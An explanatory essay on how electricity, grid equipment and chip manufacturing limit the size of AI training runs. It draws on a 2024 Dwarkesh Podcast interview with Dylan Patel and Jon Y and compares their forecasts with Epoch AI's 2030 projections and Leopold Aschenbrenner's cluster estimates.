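# Electricity and chip supply as limits on AI training: Dylan Patel and Jon Y on the Dwarkesh Podcast

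## How electricity and chips set the size of an AI training run

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP) and write 4 followed by 25 zeros as 4e25. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that training compute for the most notable models has grown 4.1x a year since 2010, mostly because of larger clusters, which are sets of AI chips networked to work on one training run. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, reports faster growth for frontier language models, at 5x a year since 2020.

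Some forecasters of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, assume that training compute will keep growing about 4x a year. That growth requires more chips and electricity every year. If power plants, grid equipment or chip factories can't keep up, transformative AI could arrive years later than they forecast.

In October 2024 Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, discussed this problem with Dylan Patel and Jon Y. Dylan Patel runs SemiAnalysis, an AI hardware research firm that publishes a newsletter, does consulting, and sells product-level data on the chip and data center supply chain. He said that almost every hyperscaler (the largest cloud companies) buys the data, as do many chipmakers and investors. This business gives him unusually good information, and he also earns money from the AI boom. Jon Y, who keeps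 his full name private, runs Asianometry, a YouTube channel on semiconductors and business history. He said he was not an expert. He admires SemiAnalysis and has endorsed it on its website, so the two guests are not fully independent sources. Dylan Patel expected scaling to continue through a series of shortages, while Jon Y mainly doubted that revenue would arrive in time to pay for it.

### The arithmetic of one run

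Four numbers fix the size of a training run:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of training

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024, is a good worked example because Meta published so much about it. Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), says the model was trained on up to 16,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time. Nvidia lists the H100's peak speed at 16-bit precision as 989 trillion operations per second, or about 1e15. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of whether scaling could continue to 2030 puts the run at 72 days, or 6.2 million seconds.

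The remaining number is the share of peak speed. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, and the whole group can stall behind its slowest member or pause to save its progress. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modeling AI infrastructure, cites 38% to 43% of peak for Meta's run. With 40%, the sum is:

16,000 × 1e15 × 0.4 × 6.2 million ≈ 4e25 FLOP

A second method gives nearly the same answer without using hardware figures. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers together and then by six gives 3.8e25 operations, the figure that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, the usual yardstick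 in 2024, took about half as many, 2e25.

A training run's power demand depends on how many chips it uses. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the networking gear, ordinary processors, cooling and power distribution that support it use more. Epoch AI puts the peak total at 1,700 watts per chip, so the Llama cluster's 16,000 chips needed about 27 megawatts. Dylan Patel's rule of thumb on the podcast was 1,200 to 1,400 watts per chip, which would make it 19 to 22 megawatts. Epoch AI compares 27 megawatts to the average use of 23,000 American households, but either estimate is modest next to the hundreds of megawatts it notes large data centers can need.

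Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute found in a joint white paper that the power demand of frontier training runs had grown 2.2x a year, with the largest runs above 100 megawatts. At that rate, a run would pass one gigawatt (a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor) about three years later.

### Two supply chains

A power plant generates electricity, and a transmission line carries it at high voltage to reduce losses over distance. Near the site, a substation transformer lowers the voltage to a level the data center can use. The data center uses some of the power for cooling and loses some in conversion, and the rest reaches the chips. Dylan Patel estimated that an efficient hyperscaler delivers 900 megawatts or more to its chips out of every gigawatt it takes in, while a converted Core Scientific site would deliver only 180 to 200 megawatts out of 300.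 Every part of this chain has to carry the whole load, so a site next to a gas plant still cannot run without a transformer.

The chips go through a longer supply chain, with fewer companies at each step. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of EUV tools, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on silicon. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses these tools to process leading-edge wafers, the silicon discs from which it cuts AI processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. TSMC then joins the processor and memory into one AI chip with a packaging method called CoWoS. Server makers mount the finished chips in servers, eight to a server in Meta's case, and the data center operator wires the servers into a cluster.

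A shortage at any step holds up everything after it. The input in shortest supply is the binding constraint, which sets the limit until its supply grows enough that another input becomes scarcer. Dean (2025) analyzed this for AI chips in *Compute Forecast*, part of AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress. Dean estimated that AI processors took up at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023, which left wafers to spare, while packaging and memory were tighter. Dean expected capacity in both to double each year, but lowered the growth estimate to 1.65x a year because newer chips are harder to make. With another 1.35x a year from chip efficiency, the world's total stock of AI computing power would grow about 2.25x a year. Dean expected wafers to become the binding constraint after 2027 and slow the growth in chip production to around 1.25x a year.

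How long a shortage lasts depends on how long it takes to build more, and the pieces differ a great deal:

- **Data center:** about 2.1 years for a gigawatt-scale site, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures.
- **Gas or solar power:** three to five years from the decision to expand, by Epoch AI's 2024 estimate. The most recent American power stations above 3 gigawatts took around five years to build.
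- **Transmission line:** often longer than the plant it serves, because of permits and land rights. Developers proposed the SunZia line between New Mexico and Arizona in 2006 and broke ground in 2023, which is slow even for a long line.
- **Chip factory:** TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024, about three and a half years later.

Manufacturers can expand packaging and memory lines much faster than they can build a new fab, at least from a small base. Dean cites reports that both expanded about 2.5x between 2023 and 2024.

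A company that orders a data center and a power plant on the same day will probably have the building first. TSMC similarly has to commit to a fab years before it knows what AI companies will want to buy. Forecasters can therefore estimate supply two years ahead mostly by counting what is already under construction, but supply six years ahead depends on decisions that nobody has made yet.

### Why a shortage need not stop growth

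The formula multiplies four numbers, so a company short of one can make up for it with another. A company that cannot get more chips, for example, can run the ones it has for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that training runs are getting about 1.4x longer each year. But a lab that trains for more than a year is using old methods while its rivals adopt better ones, so Epoch AI treats one year as the practical limit. It expects frontier runs to reach that limit around 2029, with a 90% range from 2026 to 2036. Going from Llama's 72 days to a full year multiplies compute by five, but a lab can make this gain only once.

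Better chips are a more lasting source of growth. According to Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, the operations per second a chip delivers per watt grow 1.28x a year, and its dashboard shows performance per dollar growing 1.49x a year since 2023. Lower precision also helps, because an H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. A lab that can train in 8-bit without harming the model therefore gets double the compute from the same cluster with roughly the same electricity. Because of these gains and longer training runs, power demand has grown more slowly than training compute.

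A company that cannot get a grid connection can turn to on-site generation, making its own power at the data center, usually from gas. One that cannot find enough power in one place can try multi-site training, which spreads a single run over data centers in different places but is somewhat less efficient. Both are clumsier than a large grid connection. Buyers will pay a good deal more for electricity, though, because it is a small part of the bill. Dylan Patel put it at roughly a tenth of the cost of owning a cluster, against about 80% for the servers.

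Price also decides who gets the chips that exist. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-supplied AI developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI and Anthropic using 15% to 20% between them. Those two could therefore grow faster than the chip industry by outbidding other buyers, and Epoch AI names them as the most likely cause of a roughly 30% rise in hourly chip rental prices in 2026. But if two companies with a 20% share expand a third faster than the world total, they double their share in about two and a half years and hold around 80% within five. After that, they can grow little faster than chip production.

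I would not read much precision into any of these rates, but they fit together in an informative way.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5x a year, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. If training runs also lengthen by 1.4x a year, the computing power used per run grows 3.5x a year. For that growth to reach 5x, leading runs must also use a larger share of the world's chips each year. Run length and share of chips cannot keep growing indefinitely, so a slowdown around the end of the decade is plausible even without a severe shortage. Epoch AI does not expect growth to stop then, because even with flat spending, the stock of chips would grow for years and the chips would keep improving.

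### What slower compute growth would do to AI forecasts

Forecasters have tied AI progress to computing power for decades. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces the approach back to Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs and asked when computers would match it. In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra instead estimated how much compute it would take to train a system like the brain, and allowed for better algorithms. Halving the operations an algorithm needs to reach the same result has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, so forecasters multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency and call the product effective compute.

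Algorithms matter about as much as hardware in this accounting. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that algorithmic progress is worth about 3.5x a year. A chip shortage would slow this progress too, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. In the paper's model, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute, so halving compute growth would eventually halve the rate of algorithmic progress as well.

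Whitfill and colleagues apply this to the time horizon, a measure from the research organization METR of the length, in human working time, of the software tasks an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. The time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, they project that AI will be able to do month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. As a check, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Time horizon rose with compute roughly as the theory requires, with some flattening at the top, though they do not call this result decisive.

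The result depends on the assumption that compute, not research labor, limits algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. In Thomas Kwa's model, from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), research output depends on both labor and compute. As AI automates more tasks, human researchers concentrate on the rest, so automating half the tasks doubles their effective labor.

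Kwa assumes that training compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029 and then slows gradually from 2x a year, which is well below the historical trend for training runs. Software efficiency initially improves 5x a year. The median simulation still reaches 99% automation of AI research and development in 2032. Kwa describes the inputs as "basically educated guesses", and the date depends most on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how readily more capable AI turns into automated work. A shortage of transformers or memory chips would delay AI by years if Whitfill and colleagues are right about experiments, and by rather less if automated researchers can make up for the missing chips.

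## What Dylan Patel and Jon Y said in October 2024

Dwarkesh Patel asked his guests how large training runs could get in each of the coming years. Dylan Patel gave most of the answers, and Jon Y disputed little of the engineering.

### Electricity is cheap but hard to deliver

By Dylan Patel's figures, power is only about a tenth of the cost of owning a cluster, so doubling the price of electricity would add about a tenth to the total. He made the same argument in dollars when he returned to the podcast in March 2026 for *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, saying that an H100 that costs $1.40 an hour over five years would cost $1.50 instead.

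The cost shares also explain why he dismissed the host's idea of running clusters on solar power only during the day. A cluster that sat idle for eight hours a day would lose a third of its output but save at most a third of its electricity bill, or about 3% of its total cost, so each operation would cost around 45% more.

Getting a gigawatt of power to one place is harder than paying for it. Dylan Patel said that data centers used 4% to 5% of American electricity in 2024. He thought this was manageable for the country as a whole but difficult locally, because each large site needs its own substations and transformers. In Memphis, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, dealt with this by parking 14 gas generators on trucks outside an old factory and adding batteries and whatever the grid could supply. Patel said the big cloud companies couldn't do the same while they kept their climate commitments,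 which he expected them to drop.

He was also fairly relaxed about transformers. American power demand had been flat for years, and the companies that make grid equipment had weakened, but he argued that a stagnant industry can expand within six months to three years once it trusts that the orders are real. As an example, he imagined telling these companies that their business would triple next year if they could produce enough. They might make 50% more in the first year, leaving half the orders unfilled, and triple their original output in the second. These numbers were illustrative and he cited no manufacturer, so they are weak evidence.

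Dylan Patel said China had the opposite problem, with plenty of power but a much smaller supply of AI chips. It built power plants and substations constantly and could have a gigawatt data center running in about six months. Under American export controls it could still legally buy more than a million weakened Nvidia chips a year, and it made fewer than a million of its own, but no Chinese company was known to have a cluster of 100,000. A single training run depends on how many chips one owner can bring together, so he thought that if Beijing pooled the country's chips, it could match any one American lab in 2025 or 2026 and might even reach 1e30 FLOP first. Jon Y worried that pooling would put a bureaucrat in charge and create a single point of failure.

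### One shortage behind another

By Dylan Patel's count, Nvidia had made close to 6 million chips of the H100's generation over 2023 and 2024. The largest cluster used 100,000 of them, less than 2%, so he concluded that chips would not be the main limit at first. He expected data centers to be a tighter limit in 2025 and 2026 and fabs to become a limit in 2026-27, with no clear line between the two periods.

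In 2023 everyone had blamed CoWoS packaging, which he called a convenient bottleneck. By late 2024 his list also included high-bandwidth memory, transformers, substations, power generation, batteries and cooling equipment. Companies that fixed one of these would get only 10% or 20% more computing power before they ran into the next. Growing tenfold in steps of that size would take between 13 and 25 rounds, so tenfold growth requires expanding everything at once. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that treat today's scarcest part as a permanent ceiling, and not to expect much from fixing that part alone.

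Making more AI chips meant taking over capacity on TSMC's newest production lines. Apple had usually bought more than half of the newest line's capacity. Dylan Patel thought AI could take 60% to 80% of the newest lines by 2028, compared with the 3% or less that Dean estimated for 2023. Patel believed the fabs already planned or under construction would be enough for a 1e30 run.

Jon Y called TSMC's 2-nanometer generation (N2) an economic "monstrosity" that could exist only because about five companies concentrated their spending on it. Dylan Patel agreed there was a strong argument that the industry could no longer afford the next generation without demand from AI.

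### The forecasts

| Date | Dylan Patel's forecast | What he left open |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 300,000 to 500,000 GPUs (the kind of AI chip Nvidia sells) in the largest cluster, equal to about a million H100s | Whether the chips would be at one site or several |
| 2026 | A single one-gigawatt site, and 2 to 3 gigawatts across the locations that Microsoft was connecting for OpenAI | How much efficiency a run loses when it spreads over several sites |
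| 2028 or 2029 | 1e30 FLOP for one model | Whether investors would supply several hundred billion dollars |

Dylan Patel inferred the plans for multi-site training from Microsoft's fiber-optic deals, worth more than $10 billion, and from permits that showed crews digging between certain data centers. When Dwarkesh Patel asked whether multi-site training would waste 20% or 50% of the computing power, Dylan Patel replied that only the labs knew.

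Dylan Patel counted more than pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, in the 1e30 figure. He doubted that anyone would use that much computing on pre-training. He also included post-training (the later stages that improve a model's skills and behavior), generating and checking synthetic data (training material written by other models), and some of the computing a model does when it answers questions.

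Dwarkesh Patel described 1e30 as "literally six orders of magnitude" above GPT-4 and then as 100,000 times more, which is five orders of magnitude. 1e30 is 50,000 times Epoch AI's estimate of 2e25 for GPT-4. It is also five times the 2e29 that Epoch AI considered feasible for a single training run by 2030, although Dylan Patel's total counts more kinds of work.

An H100 running for a year at 40% of its 16-bit peak performs about 1.3e22 operations, so reaching 1e30 in a year would take roughly 80 million of them, or 40 million if the lab could train with 8-bit numbers. Growing to 80 million from the million H100-equivalents he expected at the end of 2025 would require a little over fourfold growth a year for three years, or threefold for four. He had talked about clusters growing three- to sevenfold a year, so the forecast follows from his other assumptions, though it leaves little room for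 a year of slower growth.

An unscripted interview like this is good evidence of what a well-placed analyst expected and why, but weak evidence for any single number, because the speakers were working from memory and nobody stopped to check. Neither guest corrected the figure of six orders of magnitude, for example. Dylan Patel's figures on clusters and chip orders deserve the most trust, since SemiAnalysis would presumably lose customers if it were often wrong about them, but most listeners could not check them without buying its data. Patel said hedge funds provided 40% of the firm's revenue by March 2026.

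### The argument about revenue

Jon Y said of the chips, "I think TSMC can do it. They'll do it." He considered 2024 and 2025 settled and thought the critical point would come in 2026 and 2027, when the semiconductor industry would have to be convinced that AI was where the money was. He said that would take another market the size of smartphones, and that even smartphones had not driven growth like this. Dwarkesh Patel suggested Apple's revenue, about $200 billion a year, as a yardstick. Jon Y said the only product he could picture at that scale was an AI girlfriend, though he may not have been entirely serious.

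His more specific worry was GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model, which he thought was late. The whole plan assumed that GPT-5 would be impressive, and that assumption was extrapolated from a few earlier models. If it disappointed people, he said, "this is all void". He also doubted that investment would recover quickly. Investors put a lot of money into optical technology in the 1990s, then stopped in 2002 or 2003 when the fiber boom ended, and he thought the investment had never properly returned. He thought AI could stall in the same way for two decades.

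Dylan Patel answered that revenue "doesn't matter", by which he meant that it didn't matter yet. His argument was about timing:

1. Microsoft spent roughly $10 billion in 2023 and early 2024 on a cluster for OpenAI.
2. OpenAI used the cluster to train a model in mid-2024, for release at the end of the year.
3. The model would bring in revenue in 2025 and 2026.

Revenue in 2025 and 2026 therefore had to justify only the original $10 billion, not the $100 billion or more that a company might spend on chips in 2026. Investors would commit that larger sum after seeing what the new model could do, before it had earned much. He expected OpenAI to raise $50 billion to $100 billion this way by early 2025. He said GPT-4 had cost about $500 million to train and had already generated billions in recurring revenue.

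He also thought companies would keep investing out of fear, because technology executives believed that investing too little was riskier than investing too much. He compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safer bet. Companies could also commit to data centers through 2027 and decide later about the chips, which cost far more than the buildings. If AI disappointed, they could stop buying chips and not need another building for years. By his figures, private investors had put $55 billion to $60 billion into AI so far in 2024, compared with about $150 billion a year during the dot-com bubble. He added that the big technology companies' returns on capital had risen since 2022, but Jon Y objected that it was hard to tell how much of that came from AI.

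Jon Y replied that this couldn't last unless money came in, and Dylan Patel agreed. The lag delays the test of revenue by about two years, and by then costs are higher. If each generation of models costs ten times as much as the last, a model that earns back its own cost covers only a tenth of the cost of the next one.

TSMC has to start building a fab about three years before it can sell the output, so investors' patience does not guarantee that it will build one. Dylan Patel conceded that persuading TSMC would take constant effort, and that it would need to see orders from Nvidia and Google rise repeatedly. Jon Y's doubt is therefore more serious for fabs. If TSMC had lost confidence for a year in 2025, AI companies would have been short of wafers around 2028, however much money they had by then.

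### If Taiwan stopped exporting chips

The forecasts all depended on continued exports from Taiwan. Dwarkesh Patel asked what would happen if an invasion or an earthquake stopped them all.

Jon Y, who lives in Taiwan, said that people focus too much on the most advanced chips. Refrigerators and cars need older ones, and those would run out too. *Silicon Island*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, supports his point. It describes the Taiwanese company UMC as the world's third-largest foundry, meaning a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, and a key supplier of older chips for cars and industry. Dylan Patel said the stock market would crash on the first day. Within a couple of weeks, he said, companies would be rushing to build fabs and ignoring environmental rules. After six months, carmakers would have no chips left, or the military would have taken them. A modern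 car contains more than 2,000 chips.

The market shares he quoted are less well supported. He said Taiwan makes 80% of the world's 28-nanometer chips and seemed to say it makes 100% at the older 130-nanometer size, though he may have meant only the chips that certain Western companies outsource. Taiwan had 30% of capacity for logic chips (processors and similar) at 28 nanometers and older in 2022, slightly behind China, according to Semiconductor Industry Association figures in Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead*. Rhodium Group's *Running on Ice* (2023) put China and Taiwan together at around 70% of foundry capacity for 50 to 180 nanometers.

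The OECD's *The chip landscape*, from September 2025, also gives Taiwan a much smaller share than his 80%. For logic at 20 nanometers and older, it lists capacity of 2.48 million wafers a month in Taiwan, 4.23 million in China and 1.24 million in Japan. Taiwan has less than a third of that combined capacity, and including other countries would lower its share further. The OECD warns that existing data cannot reliably show where a single size such as 28 nanometers is made, so his 80% could be closer to the truth for that size alone, but none of these counts supports it. He was right that Taiwan's share is larger for more advanced chips. In the 2022 count, it rises to 40% at 10 to 22 nanometers and 69% below 10.

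The share of advanced chip capacity outside Taiwan in 2026 depends heavily on the definition of "advanced". Semiconductor Digest reports an estimate by TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, that Taiwan held 68% of capacity at 16 nanometers and newer in 2023 and would hold 60% by 2027. For chips under 20 nanometers, the OECD counts capacity of 1.55 million wafers a month in Taiwan, 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China, so at least 44% is outside Taiwan. A reasonable range for the share outside Taiwan in 2026 is therefore 35% to 45%.

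Much of that capacity can't make leading AI chips, which need a 5-nanometer or newer process. Taiwan makes more than 90% of leading-edge chips, according to the International Trade Administration's *Taiwan Country Commercial Guide*. That share may have fallen slightly, since Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometer chips to market in early 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But moving an AI chip to Intel or Samsung is slow, because engineers design it around one foundry's manufacturing and packaging methods.

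The balance should shift further as American fabs open. In March 2025, TrendForce's *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030* (2025) projected that the US would have 22% of advanced chip capacity by 2030. By December, the firm had raised that projection to about 28% and expected Taiwan's share to fall to 55%, according to SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025). Packaging is moving more slowly. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) estimated that Taiwan and mainland China had nearly 60% of the world's packaging and testing capacity, and projected that 25 of the 36 facilities announced since 2020 would be located there too.

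Dwarkesh Patel returned to the subject at the end of the March 2026 episode, asking whether the West could reduce the risk by planning to fly TSMC's process engineers out. Dylan Patel thought this would save their knowledge but not the factories. TSMC would have to rebuild in Arizona or somewhere similar, which would take a long time, and the machines it needed contain chips from Taiwan. He said that if a war destroyed the fabs, China would have a more self-contained chip industry than anyone else. He estimated that the world had been on course to add hundreds of gigawatts of AI computing a year by 2030. With only Intel and Samsung left, it might add 10 or 20 gigawatts a year, at least 90% less than the 200 he had discussed earlier in the episode.

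A sudden halt would differ from the shortages in the rest of the conversation. When transformers or memory chips run short, prices rise, factories expand, and buyers find substitutes, while the supply of everything else keeps growing. A halt would remove processors, packaging and the ordinary chips inside other equipment all at once, before anyone could build replacements. The American technology think tank ITIF (2025) cites a US government working paper in which a major disruption in Taiwan raises American prices for logic chips by 59%. AI companies could probably afford that increase, but paying more wouldn't help if there were no chips to buy.

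Taipei Times (2021) quotes an industry estimate that replacing Taiwan's foundries would take three years and $350 billion. Three years looks optimistic, because TSMC's first Arizona fab alone took about three and a half. Existing clusters would keep running in the meantime, but Dylan Patel's forecast for 2028 or 2029 depends on new chips, and most of that supply would be gone.

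## Epoch AI's model of the largest training run possible by 2030, and the replies

In August 2024, two months before the podcast, Epoch AI estimated the largest single training run a company could carry out by 2030. It concluded that 2e29 FLOP was likely feasible. That is 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4, about the same jump as from GPT-2, a 2019 model that wrote only rudimentary text, to GPT-4. A run that size would keep training compute growing about 4x a year through 2030. Epoch AI mostly set aside the question of whether anyone would pay for it.

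### How the model works

Epoch AI estimated the total supply of electricity and of chips in 2030, took the share of each that one company could devote to one run, and worked out how much training that share would allow. It entered uncertain quantities, such as the growth rate of chip production, as ranges, and a simulation drew values from those ranges many times. Some draws were linked, so fast growth in chip production tended to come with fast growth in power, since people who invest heavily in chips would presumably also invest in the power to run them.

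Epoch AI multiplied two estimates to get the 26% share available to one run. Based on reported chip shipments, the company with the most AI chips at the start of 2024, probably Google, had about a third of them. Epoch AI then assumed that such a company could put 80% of its chips into training. This second estimate is only a rule of thumb, which supposes that serving last year's model takes as much compute as training it did, and that training this year's model takes four times as much.

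Epoch AI gave these 80% intervals for 2030:

| Input | Supply for one run | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across many sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency (delays in computing and communication) | Does not apply | 3e30 to 1e32 |

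Epoch AI expected power to limit training runs first, followed by chips. Data is the most uncertain input, because nobody knows how much images, video and synthetic text can add to the text on the web. Latency, the minimum time each batch of data takes to pass through a model, limits only much larger runs. Batches have to go through in sequence, so these times add up.

### The power calculation

A 2e29 run would be about 5,000 times larger than Llama 3.1 405B's, but Epoch AI expected its power demand to grow much less. Chips would do four times as much work per watt by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic would double that, and the run would last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24:

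27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 6 GW

The power needed depends heavily on the assumed run length. Three times Llama's 72 days is about seven months, which is under the nine months that Epoch AI elsewhere treats as the longest run that makes economic sense. But a 5 GW campus would reach only 7e28 FLOP in 100 days, so a lab that wanted to finish a 2e29 FLOP run in that time would need about 14 GW.

Epoch AI estimated that American data centers could draw about 40 GW at full load in 2024. Growth of 15% a year, roughly what utilities and Goldman Sachs were forecasting, would bring that to 90 GW by 2030. Uses other than AI would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. A 26% share of that is 8 GW, so a 6 GW run would fit, with little to spare.

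The 30 GW estimate is the difference between two larger numbers, so a small change in either one changes it a lot. AI would get about 11 GW if data center capacity grew 10% a year instead of 15%, and nearly 60 GW if it grew 20%. Epoch AI described the estimate as conservative because it based the growth rate on what forecasters thought would happen, and utilities might be able to build more if AI companies paid them to.

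A single campus could probably reach 2e29 FLOP only at the top of its range, with 5 GW and a run of more than 300 days. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said 1 GW sites existed but a 5 GW site would be challenging to find. Training across several sites avoids this problem, and Epoch AI thought the engineering was manageable. The data centers would have to exchange updates after every batch, but even over an 11,000-kilometer loop of fiber, the signals' travel time would add only about a tenth of a second per batch. A single 2024-era network switch would limit the run to about 3e28 FLOP, but companies can add more switches and fiber at a modest cost compared with the chips.

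The grid was a bigger worry. In the United States, new power plants had recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection, transmission lines typically took about ten years, and transformers could take two years to arrive. Gas plants would need more pipelines, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon had all promised to become carbon neutral by 2030. Buying power directly from an existing plant could also face opposition. When Amazon tried to buy 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities sought to limit it to 300, arguing that the deal avoided shared grid costs.

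Epoch AI didn't think the price of electricity would stop AI companies from scaling up training. Having to pay for gas plants with carbon capture would add about 20% to the cost of their chips in 2024 and 40% by 2030. The percentage rises because chips get cheaper faster than they get more energy-efficient. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), an article in the magazine Works in Progress, similarly argues that America has enough electricity for its data centers but struggles to get it to them.

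### The chip calculation

A 2e29 FLOP run would take about 16 million H100-equivalents working for six months at 40% of their 8-bit speed, which Epoch AI rounded up to almost 20 million. Its median projection was that one company could have 100 million available for training, enough for 9e29 FLOP. The median is well above the requirement, but the bottom of the range, 20 million, barely meets it. For comparison, Epoch AI lists 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the largest single site planned for the start of 2028.

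Epoch AI assumed that CoWoS and HBM would limit chip production before wafer supply did. TSMC was more than doubling its CoWoS capacity in 2024 and planned to expand it by 60% a year through 2026. Forecasts of HBM growth ranged from 45% to 60% a year. Epoch AI therefore assumed the number of AI processors would grow by 30% to 100% a year, with each year's chips about 44% faster than the previous year's.

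Wafers looked plentiful because AI used such a small share of them. One wafer yields about 28 H100s, so the 2 million H100s expected in 2024 would take roughly 5% of TSMC's 5-nanometer capacity. Epoch AI assumed that data center GPUs would get about 20% of leading-edge wafers through 2030.

That assumption looks doubtful at the upper end of Epoch AI's growth range. If AI chip output doubled every year from 5% of a production line, it would fill the whole line by about 2029. This is essentially why Dean expected wafers to run short after 2027, and why Dylan Patel's forecast for AI's share of the newest lines was at least three times as high. Epoch AI did work out an extreme case, in which a run of 1e30 to 2e31 FLOP would be possible if TSMC gave all its 5-nanometer and newer capacity to AI chips, and if packaging and memory kept up.

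### How it compares with Dylan Patel's 1e30

Some of the fivefold gap between 2e29 and 1e30 FLOP exists because Dylan Patel counted work beyond a single training run. In Epoch AI's power model, a company with a third of American AI capacity would have 10 GW in 2030. Using all of it for a year, for every purpose, would come to about 6e29 FLOP, which closes most of the gap.

Dylan Patel expected a 1e30 run in 2028 or 2029. Growth of 4x a year would have brought the largest run to only between 1e28 and 5e28 by then. His figure is within Epoch AI's 2030 ranges for chips and multi-site power, but he expected companies to reach it at least a year earlier.

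The two forecasts also share some evidence. Epoch AI relied on SemiAnalysis for its estimate that AI data centers in North America had 3 GW of capacity at the end of 2023, checked its total for all data centers against the firm's data, and used the firm's forecast of 8% annual growth in other uses. It also thanked Dylan Patel in its acknowledgments. The two forecasts are therefore less independent than they appear, though the utility forecasts and much of the chip analysis came from elsewhere.

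### Arguments for larger runs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a bolder forecast in June 2024. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he extrapolated from GPT-4's cluster at about 3x growth a year. He arrived at a cluster of 10 million H100-equivalents and 10 GW in 2028, then one of 100 million and 100 GW in 2030, at a cost of more than $1 trillion. The 2030 cluster alone would use over 20% of the electricity that the United States produced in 2024. Aschenbrenner has since started a hedge fund based on the essay's thesis, so he now has a financial stake in the forecast. Fortune (2026) describes the fund as a multibillion-dollar business.

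Aschenbrenner thought natural gas could supply the power. The Marcellus and Utica shale fields around Pennsylvania already produced enough gas to generate nearly 150 GW. By his estimate, 100 GW would take about 1,200 new wells, which 40 drilling rigs could finish in under a year. The power plants would cost about $100 billion and take around two years to build. He said the remaining barriers were climate commitments, permits and environmental reviews, which he called "entirely self-made".

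Aschenbrenner's 100 million H100-equivalents match Epoch AI's median for chips, so the disagreement is mostly about power. He assumed one kilowatt per H100-equivalent through 2030. Epoch AI started at 1,700 watts but expected a fourfold efficiency improvement to reduce that to about 425 watts. At that rate, his cluster would need about 43 GW, just inside the upper limit of Epoch AI's range. Aschenbrenner anticipated this and said that if chips became much more efficient, he would expect companies to use the same power for more computing.

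Gas may be easier to find than turbines. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, says the three largest manufacturers expected to sell about 100 GW of gas turbines over five years, so Aschenbrenner's cluster alone would need all of them. The essay argues that money could solve this, because power generation is only about 7% of a data center's cost, and paying double for those turbines would give the manufacturers enough extra money to cover 20 years of their capital spending. The essay seems right about the incentive, but the manufacturers would still need time to expand.

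Aschenbrenner's figures for the whole industry are harder to reconcile with Epoch AI's. He projected that AI would use four times TSMC's 2024 leading-edge capacity by 2030. Epoch AI expected that capacity to grow by 5% to 20% a year, so the total for all customers would be only 1.3 to 3 times its 2024 level. Aschenbrenner accepted that TSMC would have to build dozens of large fabs and thought the biggest obstacle might be that it wouldn't try.

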